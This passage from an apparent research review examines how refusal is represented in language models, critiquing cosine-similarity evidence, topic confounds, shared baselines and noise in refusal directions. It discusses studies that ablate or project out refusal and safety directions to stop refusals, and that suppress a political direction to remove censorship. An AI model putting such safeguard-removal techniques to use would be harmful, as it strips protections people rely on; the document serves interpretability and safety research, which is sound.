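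Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of backup features for refusal. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, some features that were inactive in a normal run became active after the researchers suppressed earlier ones. When the researchers did not suppress these features too, the intervention stopped far fewer refusals. This pattern would not appear if later layers merely carried forward an earlier decision.

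In Llama, though, 74% of these features became active on tokens of the system prompt, almost all of them on the marker that opens the text. Because that marker comes before the user's request and attention only carries information forward, activity there can't depend on what the user asked, so it may be a side effect of the intervention. The evidence from Gemma is stronger because its backup features became active on a wider range of tokens.

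A convincing test for backups would check that they respond specifically to the loss of refusal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ran this kind of check for a different task. Removing other sets of attention heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups (AUC 0.40), while removing the correct set did (AUC about 0.94). True redundancy should also have the pattern derived in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), in which inserting any one signal is enough to change the response but removing any one is not. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found don't fit this pattern well, since removing one often stopped a refusal. They look more like signals that add together to reach a single threshold.

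Replacing activations one layer at a time can show where the response stops depending on new information about the prompt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that removing harmful content from a Llama model's activations reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, removing it had no clear effect, but adding it still increased refusal by 0.14 on the study's scale. In an OLMo model, removing harmful content still had a large effect at layer 16.

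## Whether the directions track the topic or the decision to refuse

Most of the refusal directions used to support these three views come from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, so a "refusal direction" may partly represent topic, and the degree to which it does may change from layer to layer.

Suppose that at some layer the average refused prompt differs from the average answered prompt by $t + r$, where $t$ comes from the topic and $r$ from the decision to refuse. If $t$ and $r$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the measured direction and $r$ is

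$$\frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|t\|^2 + \|r\|^2}}.$$

Suppose the measured direction is $t + r$, where $t$ represents the topic, $r$ represents refusal, and the two are orthogonal. If $t$ has length 3 at every layer, while $r$ grows from 1 in an early layer to 4 in a late one, the cosine between $t + r$ and $r$ rises from 0.32 to 0.80. The measured direction would mostly reflect the topic early on and refusal later, but a researcher would call it a refusal direction at both depths. Either component could separate the two sets of prompts, so good separation doesn't reveal the mixture. Successful steering doesn't rule it out either, because adding $t + r$ on a harmless prompt also adds $r$, which could cause the refusal by itself. Harmfulness may be a further component, as Zhao and colleagues found that models represent it separately from refusal.

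### Directions that share a baseline

One way to look for a refusal component is to compute separate refusal directions for several topics, such as weapons and fraud, and compare them. Any part they share could be the decision to refuse, but it could also come from how the directions were computed. Researchers often subtract the same harmless prompts from every refused set, and this alone makes the directions similar, as with Piras and colleagues' 16 directions.

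Let the average activation be $c + a$ for refused prompts on one topic, $c + b$ for refused prompts on another, and $c + o$ for the harmless prompts. The two refusal directions are then $a - o$ and $b - o$. Suppose that the offsets $a$, $b$ and $o$ are mutually perpendicular and all have length $s$. The dot product of the directions is

$$(a - o)\cdot(b - o) = a\cdot b - a\cdot o - o\cdot b + o\cdot o = s^2.$$

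Each direction has length $\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{2}\,s$, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{s^2}{2s^2} = 0.5.$$

This similarity arises because both directions start at the harmless average. The three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart even though the offsets $a$ and $b$ have no component in common, including one for refusal.

If $o$ has a different length $k$, the cosine is $k^2/(s^2 + k^2)$. It falls to 0.2 when $k$ is half of $s$ and rises to 0.8 when $k$ is twice $s$. The effect is therefore smaller when the harmless average is closer to $c$ than the refused averages are. It disappears if each direction has its own harmless set and those sets' offsets are also perpendicular. Matching each harmless set to the topic of its refused set is better still, because the subtraction then removes the topic as well.

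Now suppose that both refused sets also contain the same refusal component, of length $q$ and perpendicular to everything else. The cosine becomes

$$\frac{k^2 + q^2}{s^2 + k^2 + q^2}.$$

The cosine alone can't distinguish a shared baseline from a shared refusal component, since $k$ and $q$ affect it in the same way. The offsets can also change from layer to layer. If $q$ is zero and $s$ grows from $k$ in the middle layers to $2k$ in the late ones, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Refusal directions for the two topics would seem to become distinct in the late layers, even though neither contains a refusal component.

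### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives enough detail to test for this effect. It compares directions for 11 categories of prompt at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Most categories concern safety or content policy, but four cover requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. Each direction comes from 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts.

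Recomputing a direction from other prompts in the same category gives average cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories.

Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, which is part of the WildGuardMix dataset. The eleventh uses XSTest for both its harmless and its refused prompts. The refused prompts for the other ten come from WildGuardMix, SorryBench or CoCoNot. The four categories listed above all come from CoCoNot, and the table shows their average cosine similarity with various safety and policy directions, calculated from the published cosines.

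| Safety or policy direction | Refused prompts from | Harmless prompts from | Average cosine with the four CoCoNot directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
| Four SorryBench categories | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The second row is closest to the case in the derivation, because its refused prompts come from two datasets and its harmless prompts from a third. Its average of 0.48 is almost exactly what a shared baseline would produce without any common refusal component. The cosine is higher when the refused prompts also come from the same dataset. It is lower when a direction takes both its refused and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, probably because the subtraction cancels whatever is specific to that dataset. Similarity is low with XSTest, which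 shares neither the refused nor the harmless prompts.

Much of the apparent overlap between safety refusals and other refusals may therefore come from the choice of prompts. But that doesn't explain the cosine of 0.63 between the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, because each uses harmless prompts from its own dataset. The component they share could be harmfulness rather than refusal. The study labels the XSTest category "over-refusal", but its refused side comes from 200 unsafe prompts, according to an appendix.

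#### Refusals with harmfulness held fixed

A better test in the same study sorts prompts into four groups by whether they are harmful and whether Gemma refused them. The usual refusal direction runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. A second direction runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones. The cosine between the two is about 0.10, so only about 1% of the usual direction's squared length lies along the second.

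Noise can't explain such a low cosine. When each direction is estimated separately from two halves of the data, the two estimates have a cosine of 0.92 for the usual direction and 0.77 for the second. If the true directions were identical, noise of that size would reduce their cosine only to about $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.77} \approx 0.84$. The result is strong evidence that the usual direction at this layer mostly reflects something other than a general decision to refuse.

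The second direction may not represent such a decision either, because it varies between datasets. A version from XSTest, which had only 23 wrongly refused prompts, has a cosine of about 0.15 with the version from the larger dataset. The XSTest version is more similar to the usual refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.53. Wrongly refused prompts often resemble harmful ones, perhaps in different ways in each dataset.

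The study also computes the direction from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused. This direction has a cosine of 0.47 with the usual refusal direction. Both directions end at the average of refused harmful prompts, so by the same triangle argument their cosine would be 0.5 even without a common refusal component.

The most useful comparison is between two directions that share no average. One runs from answered to refused harmful prompts, and the other from answered to refused harmless prompts. Their cosine is 0.28, or 0.24 with an XSTest version of the first direction, both far above the chance level of about 0.02. Some component of the activation at this layer therefore seems to track whether the model refuses, regardless of whether the prompt is harmful, but it is a modest part of either direction. Within each group, refused and answered prompts could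 still differ in wording or severity.

#### What steering changes

Despite their different angles, all 11 directions had similar effects when the researchers added them at high strength. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which Gemma refused before steering. With any of the directions added, it refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses.

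The effects are less similar at lower strengths. At a strength of 30 instead of 100, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the four CoCoNot directions in the table, and 56% to 82% with the others. In Qwen-7B, adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about their original level. The results at high strength may be nearly identical partly because refusal rates had reached their ceiling.

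On harmful prompts that the model already refused, the directions also changed the reasons it gave. Another language model classified all the refusals Gemma gave under the directions for personal and unsupported requests as appeals to Gemma's own limitations. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of responses said the request was unclear, while safety directions mostly produced references to harm or ethics. The directions therefore contain information about the grounds for refusing, as well as whatever makes refusal more likely. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for personal requests most often produced safety refusals.

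Projecting out a safety direction had a more selective effect. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts it had previously refused in each safety and policy category, but still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in the other four categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than the safety direction. The study also reports that projecting out a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in three models. In its appendix, however, those percentages are for directions built in other ways, and the averages for the direction built from all 11 categories are 35% to 46%. This discrepancy weakens the evidence for a large component common to every kind of refusal.

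#### Shared and specific features

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 categories. Adding the average direction of each category's top ten features also increased refusals, while adding randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

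The study describes the common features as a core shared by different refusals, with more specific features determining their style. The ten-feature experiment supports a causal role for some of the common features, but the overlap of nearly 900 features is harder to interpret. Most sparse features are inactive on any given prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly differ between refused and answered prompts. Lists from contrasts unrelated to refusal would show how much overlap to expect without a common refusal core.

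The feature labels also suggest that the core doesn't only represent the decision to refuse. Several common features represent harmful or prohibited content, and one was labelled as harmful public communications on the full dataset but as unsupported media requests on part of CoCoNot. More specific features responded to requests for exact predictions or drawings. A language model labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most strongly, so the labels describe the requests better than the responses.

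#### The appendices on topic and rationale

The study addresses the topic confound in two appendices. In the first, a language model labelled the subject of every refused prompt without seeing its refusal category. The labels fell into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 refusal categories, and technology and health in ten each. The researchers conclude that subject alone can't explain the differences between directions.

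This shows that no category consists of a single subject, but it doesn't remove the confound, because a difference of means depends on the proportions of subjects in each set. Two categories could both include politics and technology in very different proportions. The labels also cover only the refused prompts, but the subjects in the shared harmless pool affect ten of the directions too.

In the second appendix, a language model rewrote the 32 refused prompts used to compute a direction so that they kept their subject but invited a different kind of refusal. The researchers recomputed the direction from the new prompts and added it while Gemma processed 50 harmful requests. When the language model rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond Gemma's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing Gemma's limitations from 6 without steering to 26. Three rewrites the other way,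 into safety prompts, raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites had no clear effect.

The first result is good evidence that a direction's effect on the wording can change while the subject of its source prompts stays the same. The gains of four to seven responses are too small to add much evidence. However, comparing steered replies with unsteered ones may understate the change. Gemma's refusals under the original capability directions cited its limitations almost every time, so a rebuilt direction that gives 31 safety refusals out of 50 probably differs from the original. The study's conclusion that the directions primarily track the rationale for refusing is plausible for some categories, but a rationale isn't the same as the decision to refuse.

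### Political and safety directions

Political questions offer another test, because models from different developers respond to them very differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) computed a political direction from 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. It computed a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The two directions have separate baselines, so the triangle argument gives no reason to expect them to be similar. The table shows their cosine similarity at different depths.

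| Layers | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 32–36 | – | −0.06 | – | – | −0.02 |

In four models, the cosine is close to zero at nearly every depth. Frank recomputed it on resampled sets of prompts and reports that the 95% intervals for these models include zero at every depth. In GLM-4-9B, the directions almost coincide at layer 6 and are roughly perpendicular by layer 26. On its own, the GLM-4-9B result would look like strong support for the late-layer view, because a single signal for unwelcome content would seem to split into political sensitivity and harm as depth increases.

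However, the curve depends on the prompts. When Frank defined the political direction with 24 other prompts that covered more subjects and tones, GLM's cosine at layer 6 was 0.16 instead of 0.93, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Frank's explanation is that a narrow political direction shares more with the safety direction than a broad one does. Some superficial difference between the prompts and their controls could also produce a high cosine so early in the model, but the study didn't test for this.

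An earlier set of eight safety pairs gave different results. The cosine for Yi was 0.83 with eight pairs and 0.06 with 120. With the larger set, Qwen3-8B's values in the middle layers fell from 0.14–0.45 to at most 0.06, while GLM's value at layer 6 rose from −0.11 to 0.93. Frank attributes the earlier results to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

The number of pairs doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between Yi's values of 0.06 and 0.83. When the study drew random samples of eight pairs from the larger set, Yi's 95% interval was only 0.10 wide. The original eight pairs probably also differed from the larger set in content. A larger sample reduces noise, but it can't correct for prompts that represent the wrong contrast.

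The political and safety directions both come from comparing kinds of prompts, regardless of whether the model refused, and the models answered most of the political ones. The low cosines are therefore evidence that models represent political sensitivity and harm differently, but they don't show that separate mechanisms handle the two kinds of refusal. In Qwen3-8B, intervening on the safety direction changed responses to political questions, even though the two directions had a cosine of only about 0.05.

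#### Null probes and held-out topics

A probe can separate prompts perfectly by topic alone, so perfect accuracy on its training prompts isn't evidence that it has detected refusal. The study's classifiers perfectly separated the 48 political and control prompts at every layer tested, but they did the same for food against technology, science against history and geography against music. In Qwen3-8B, classifiers even fitted randomly shuffled labels perfectly from layer 3 onwards, which isn't surprising with 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions.

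Frank therefore trained classifiers on five political subjects and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was between 92% and 100% in eight models, compared with about 50% in a similar test with shuffled labels. So the classifiers learned something more general than the individual subjects. But all six subjects concern China, so a classifier could succeed by recognising questions about China without detecting political sensitivity, let alone a decision to refuse.

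The test sets were small, with two to eight prompts per subject, and Frank selected the best layers, which ranged from 8 to 30, after seeing the results. Detecting political content in a model also doesn't establish that the model will refuse it. Probes could detect political content in Yi, although it refused none of the political prompts in English.

#### Intervening on the political direction

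To test whether the political direction affects responses, Frank subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. A multiple of 1 would remove that component, but Frank used multiples from 2 to 20 in Qwen3-8B, which reversed it and usually enlarged it. The model then gave the wrong event or date in 59% of 96 responses, for example by naming Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. After the same kind of intervention on the safety direction, none of 48 responses gave the wrong event and 6% gave the wrong date.

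This suggests that Qwen's political direction contains information about the subject, as a topic direction would. The result is less conclusive because the political intervention was strong enough to make 19% of responses incoherent. In three other models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. These changes are too small to support the study's conclusion that the intervention cleanly removes censorship in most of the models.

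The evidence from outright refusals is also mixed. Frank reports that the political direction eliminated refusals, while directions for sentiment and formality, and random vectors, changed refusal rates by no more than 8.3 percentage points. But a direction built from a wider range of political prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. A replication used separate prompts for choosing the intervention's strength and for testing it, but it couldn't have shown a reduction because the model refused none of the test prompts even without the intervention.

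Models can also slant political answers without refusing. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B gave no outright refusals to 16 political prompts in Chinese, but their answers received the highest possible score for following the Communist Party's line. Qwen3-8B, an earlier model, refused 4 of the 16. Another language model assigned the scores, and in a related test it identified evasion about three times as often as a human did, so the exact scores are uncertain. Comparing refused prompts with answered ones would miss this kind of response, so the comparison would need to be between slanted and factual answers to the same question.

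### Separate vectors for topic and refusal

An earlier steering method used separate vectors for topic and response. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used a condition vector to detect a kind of prompt and a refusal vector to produce a refusal. If the similarity between a prompt's activation and the condition vector passed a threshold, they added the refusal vector while the model generated its reply.

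For the topic conditions, the researchers had a language model rewrite each of 1,300 harmless prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. The versions had similar sentence structures. For example, a request for three adjectives to describe a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law. This reduces differences in format between topics, although some topics are still more harmful than others.

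Lee and colleagues built their refusal vector from 100 harmless instructions, which they combined with typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. Both sets used the same instructions, so the topics largely cancelled out in the vector. But because the activations were measured over the openings, the vector may contain the wording of a refusal as well as the choice to refuse.

In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, adding the refusal vector on every prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 92%, so the vector could produce refusals on almost any topic. Adding it only when the condition vector detected harm raised refusals of harmful requests from 19% to 83%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only to 2.4%.

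Across eight models, the most effective condition checks were at layers 2 to 15, mostly between 3 and 8, and Lee and colleagues added the refusal vector starting at layer 10 or later. This fits the idea that models represent topics before they determine their responses. But the refusal layers were chosen by hand, and a rule outside the model linked the condition check to the refusal vector. The experiment shows that topic can be readable in early layers and that adding a separate vector in later layers can produce refusals, but not that the models' ordinary refusals depend on the same two steps.

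### Topic directions across languages

A refusal direction that is the same in English and Chinese can't consist only of English vocabulary, but it may still track the topic, because topic directions are also similar across languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, computed directions for concepts such as animals and money in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. In four models, directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages.

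Directions for the same topic in different languages were most similar in the early middle layers. Schut and colleagues found that language accounts for part of the remaining difference, and that correcting for it made the directions more similar. Two directions for the same topic can therefore be less similar in later layers. Neither similarity across languages nor greater distinctness in the late layers is enough to show that a direction represents the decision to refuse.

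Changing the language of a question is more useful when it changes the model's response. Frank found that GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 political questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Researchers could compare a question that the model refuses in Chinese with the English version that it answers, then subtract the same difference for questions that it answers in both languages. This would hold the topic fixed and remove the average effect of language. Three refusals are too few for a reliable estimate, but a larger set of questions could provide one.

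### Designs that separate topic from decision

Son and colleagues' matched groups reduce the topic confound, although the refused and answerable prompts can still differ in content. Xu and colleagues' statements and questions can hold the proposition fixed if researchers take the difference between the refused and answered versions of each proposition before averaging. The main remaining difference is then grammatical form. Including some propositions where the model answers the statement and refuses the question, and others where it does the reverse, would help to cancel that difference.

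When a model refuses a prompt on some attempts and answers it on others, comparing those attempts keeps the topic and wording of the prompt fixed. But the activations at the last prompt token are identical on every attempt, apart from small numerical variation, because random sampling begins only after that token. Any difference between the attempts must therefore come from the tokens that the model generates, where the wording of the reply is a new confound. This comparison can't locate a decision that the model makes before it starts writing.

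For activations before the reply, the best comparison among these studies groups prompts by both harmfulness and whether the model refuses. It gives separate refusal directions for harmful and harmless prompts, and the two directions share no group average. Matching the topics and wording of the refused and answered prompts within each category would strengthen the comparison. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the cosine of 0.28 only for layer 20 of one model. Repeating the calculation at every layer would show whether the component that tracks the model's response grows in the late layers or is already as strong in the middle ones.

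## How far a cosine similarity can be trusted

Repeating that comparison at every layer would give a curve of cosine similarity against depth. The curve might rise or fall because the model represents refusal differently at different depths, but the change might also come from noisier directions at some layers, a few very large coordinates there, or the method that produced the directions.

### Noise in the directions

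A direction computed from a limited number of prompts is the true direction plus an error, where the true direction is the one that unlimited prompts of the same kind would give. Write the two estimates as $a + e_a$ and $b + e_b$. If the errors are independent, then in thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $a$ and $b$. They hardly change the dot product, but they make both vectors longer, so

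$$\cos(a + e_a,\; b + e_b) \approx \cos(a, b)\,\sqrt{r_a r_b}, \qquad r_a = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|e_a\|^2}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the reliability of the first direction and $r_b$ is the reliability of the second. Reliability is also the expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate samples, so researchers can measure it by splitting their prompts in half.

Suppose two directions have a true cosine of 0.60 and reliabilities of $r_a = 0.65$ and $r_b = 0.60$. The observed cosine is then $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.65 \times 0.60} \approx 0.37$, and the angle between them appears to be 68 degrees instead of 53. Dividing the observed cosine by $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$ recovers the true value.

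Reliability can also change with depth. If both directions had a reliability of 0.5 in the middle layers and 0.9 in the late ones, a constant true cosine of 0.60 would appear to rise from 0.30 to 0.54. If reliability fell in the late layers instead, noise alone would make the directions look more distinct there.

Splitting the prompts gives the reliability of a half-sized sample. With $k$ times as many prompts, the squared length of the error is $k$ times smaller, and a reliability of $r$ becomes

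$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

*From Stories to Features* provides enough data to check this formula. Its 1,036 concept directions come from synthetic stories that contrast each concept with an opposite. With eight stories on each side, directions from separate samples have a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. From these values, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, which matches the study's measurements. It also predicts that the 60 to 90 prompt pairs Frank recommends as a minimum would give these concepts a reliability of 0.83 to 0.91.

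Directions computed from just eight stories separated new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93. Good separation is therefore weak evidence that a direction is accurate enough to compare with another.

Directions from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories on each side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, higher than the 0.98 or so that the formula predicts from the small samples. The larger split kept each story with the opposite story written from the same setup, while the small samples drew the two sides separately, so matching probably removed much of the noise. However, directions converged more slowly for concepts whose two sides used similar words, and truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% in every model. Matched prompts for refusal also share most of their words, so they may need larger samples than the usual harmful and harmless prompts.

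### When samples are shared

The correction assumes the two errors are independent. If both directions are computed by subtracting the average activation over the same harmless prompts, they share the sampling error in that average. Suppose the two true directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each average activation has an error of length 0.5. Each estimated direction contains two such errors, so its squared length is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$. The shared error contributes 0.25 to the dot product, so the cosine is $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$ instead of 0. This sampling effect is in addition to the effect of a shared baseline, which remains even with unlimited prompts.

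Shared samples can also make a direction seem more reliable than it is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes directions from small samples of prompt pairs and compares them with a reference direction from 500 pairs. For most of its 36 datasets, the cosine exceeds 0.9 with 100 pairs, and the study concludes that about 150 are usually enough. But the small samples come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the pairs contained only noise, the direction from a sample of 100 would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500} \approx 0.45$ with the reference. A cosine of 0.9 with the reference implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between directions from two separate samples of 100.

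Splitting a dataset at random can leave related examples in both halves, such as recordings of the same speaker. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction is the difference of means between recordings with that emotion and neutral ones. The 800 recordings per emotion came from only ten speakers, so Kuli compared directions built from one half of the speakers with directions built from the other half.

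At layer 24, estimates of the anger direction from separate speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with the surprise direction. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Without the comparisons between estimates of the same emotion, 0.60 would look like moderate similarity. If the surprise direction is about as reliable as the other two, correcting for noise in the estimates puts its true cosine with anger between 0.92 and 0.96. Yet a classifier told anger from surprise with 88% accuracy at the same layer, so the model represents the difference. The two directions may be so similar partly because both were computed by subtracting neutral speech, and using separate speakers doesn't remove the effect of this shared baseline.

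Cosines between emotions were about a third lower when each direction used a different five speakers than when both used all ten. Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity, but some of it must be noise, because each direction was computed from half as many speakers. By the formula above, that would lower the cosines by about a fifth even if the directions shared no speaker-specific error.

In a study of refusal, topics and prompt templates correspond to the speakers. Splitting the prompts by topic can show how much the direction depends on weapons, but a random split can't, because it puts weapons prompts in both halves. Adding more prompts from the same source doesn't solve this problem. In *From Stories to Features*, directions from stories by two different text generators have a median cosine of about 0.87, although a direction from either generator classifies the other's stories almost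 perfectly.

A concept's direction also depends on how the prompt is presented, for example whether a story appears as the user's message or the assistant's. Changing the presentation rotated directions most for concepts about how a response is produced, such as verbosity, and least for emotional and moral ones. Refusal is also a way of responding, so it may be one of the concepts more sensitive to presentation.

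### Uneven activation spaces

Cosine similarity gives the most weight to the coordinates with the largest values. Suppose two activations both have the value 30 in one coordinate, while their other coordinates are unrelated and have a combined length of 10. Their cosine is $900/(900 + 100) = 0.9$, although they agree in only one coordinate out of thousands.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the activations of two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this effect in GPT-2 and similar models to a few coordinates, often just one to three, which were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread made cosines reflect similarities in meaning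 better.

Newer models also have very large coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few enormous values at particular tokens, such as the first one in the text. These values appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the model and shrink near the end. The cosine between two activations can therefore fall in the last layers because a large shared coordinate has shrunk, even if the model's representation of the concept hasn't changed.

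Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all activations share. Kuli did this with embeddings from a separate emotion classifier, where unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.713 before the subtraction. Computing a concept direction as a difference of means also cancels the shared part, so an uneven activation space affects cosines between concept directions less than cosines between activations.

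The remaining variation can still be uneven, which raises the chance level. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each of $d$ perpendicular axes on which the activations vary independently. For two unrelated differences of means, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

If all axes have equal variance, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If ten of the 4,096 axes have 100 times the variance of the rest, it rises to about 0.06. A cosine of 0.1 would then be less than two standard deviations from zero instead of more than six.

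The variances change from layer to layer, and so does the cosine similarity expected by chance. Comparing a concept direction with random vectors whose coordinates are independent won't show this, because those vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. A better control, like Gangloff's for heatmaps, uses directions computed from random groups of real prompts.

#### What the cosine measures

Even without noise, a cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate, and it may be possible to change those scales without changing the model's behaviour. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for simple linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model scores an item by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Two items with vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate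 of every item vector and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by three, all the scores stay the same, but the two item vectors become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8.

This freedom to rescale individual coordinates doesn't carry over exactly to the residual stream, because layers usually divide an activation by its overall size before using it, and tripling one coordinate would change that size. But layers then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, so unlike cosine similarity, they don't treat all coordinates equally.

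Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a different inner product to replace the ordinary dot product. A language model scores each possible next token with a vector for that token. If $C$ is the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary, the new inner product is

$$\langle x, y \rangle = x^\top C^{-1} y.$$

This measure was chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. It suits the space in which the model scores its next token, but there is no equally clear reason to use it at layer 12, so it doesn't settle how to compare middle layers with late ones. A practical alternative is to calculate the curve twice, once with the original coordinates and once with coordinates rescaled to equal spread at each layer. A peak that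 appears in only one of the two curves depends on the choice of measure.

### Difference of means or classifier

A difference of means uses only the two averages. A classifier also takes account of how activations vary around those averages. One of the classifiers in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, linear discriminant analysis, makes the relation between the two methods explicit. Its direction is

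$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within the two sets. If activations vary equally in every direction, $w$ and $v$ are parallel. Suppose instead that $v = (1, 1)$ and that the variances are 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Then $w \propto (1, 0.25)$, and its cosine with $v$ is 0.86.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares difference-of-means directions with directions from a logistic regression classifier at every layer of two models. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen.

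Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, which makes the classifier turn its boundary to reduce errors. For overlap to have this effect, the activations must also vary more in some directions than in others, because two overlapping sets with equal spread in every direction would still give parallel directions.

High agreement between methods doesn't show that a direction is reliable, because both methods use the same activations and so share much of their sampling error. Agreement also depends on the classifier's settings. Logistic regression usually penalises long weight vectors, and for sets of equal size, its direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. Agreement can be much lower, as with the cosine of 0.46 between the two directions for refusals and wrong answers in a small model.

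The choice of texts can matter more than the choice of method. Nguyen and colleagues computed two difference-of-means directions for acknowledging a hint, one from the model's own replies and one from replies written to a template. At the same layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

The better method depends on the purpose and the behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested both methods in Llama-3.1-8B. On unfamiliar data, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but adding the difference of means did more to change the model's judgement of whether they were present. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio suspect this was partly due to their data, in which the sycophantic and candid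 replies differed mainly in the final word. A claim about late layers is therefore stronger if it holds for both methods.

### Rotation from layer to layer

Nguyen and colleagues compare directions from different layers directly because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In Gemma-3 12B, they found a cosine of 0.82 between the direction for one kind of hint at layer 15 and the direction for another kind at layer 41. This is hard to reconcile with *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, where the cosine between the same concept's directions at different layers falls to about 0.5 when the layers are two apart and near chance when they are eight apart.

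Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, but this doesn't guarantee that a direction stays stable or that two layers use it in the same way. If later layers only added perpendicular vectors, a cosine of 0.5 between directions two layers apart would mean that the difference vector had doubled in length. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in eight layers, so the layers probably also cancel part of the existing vector.

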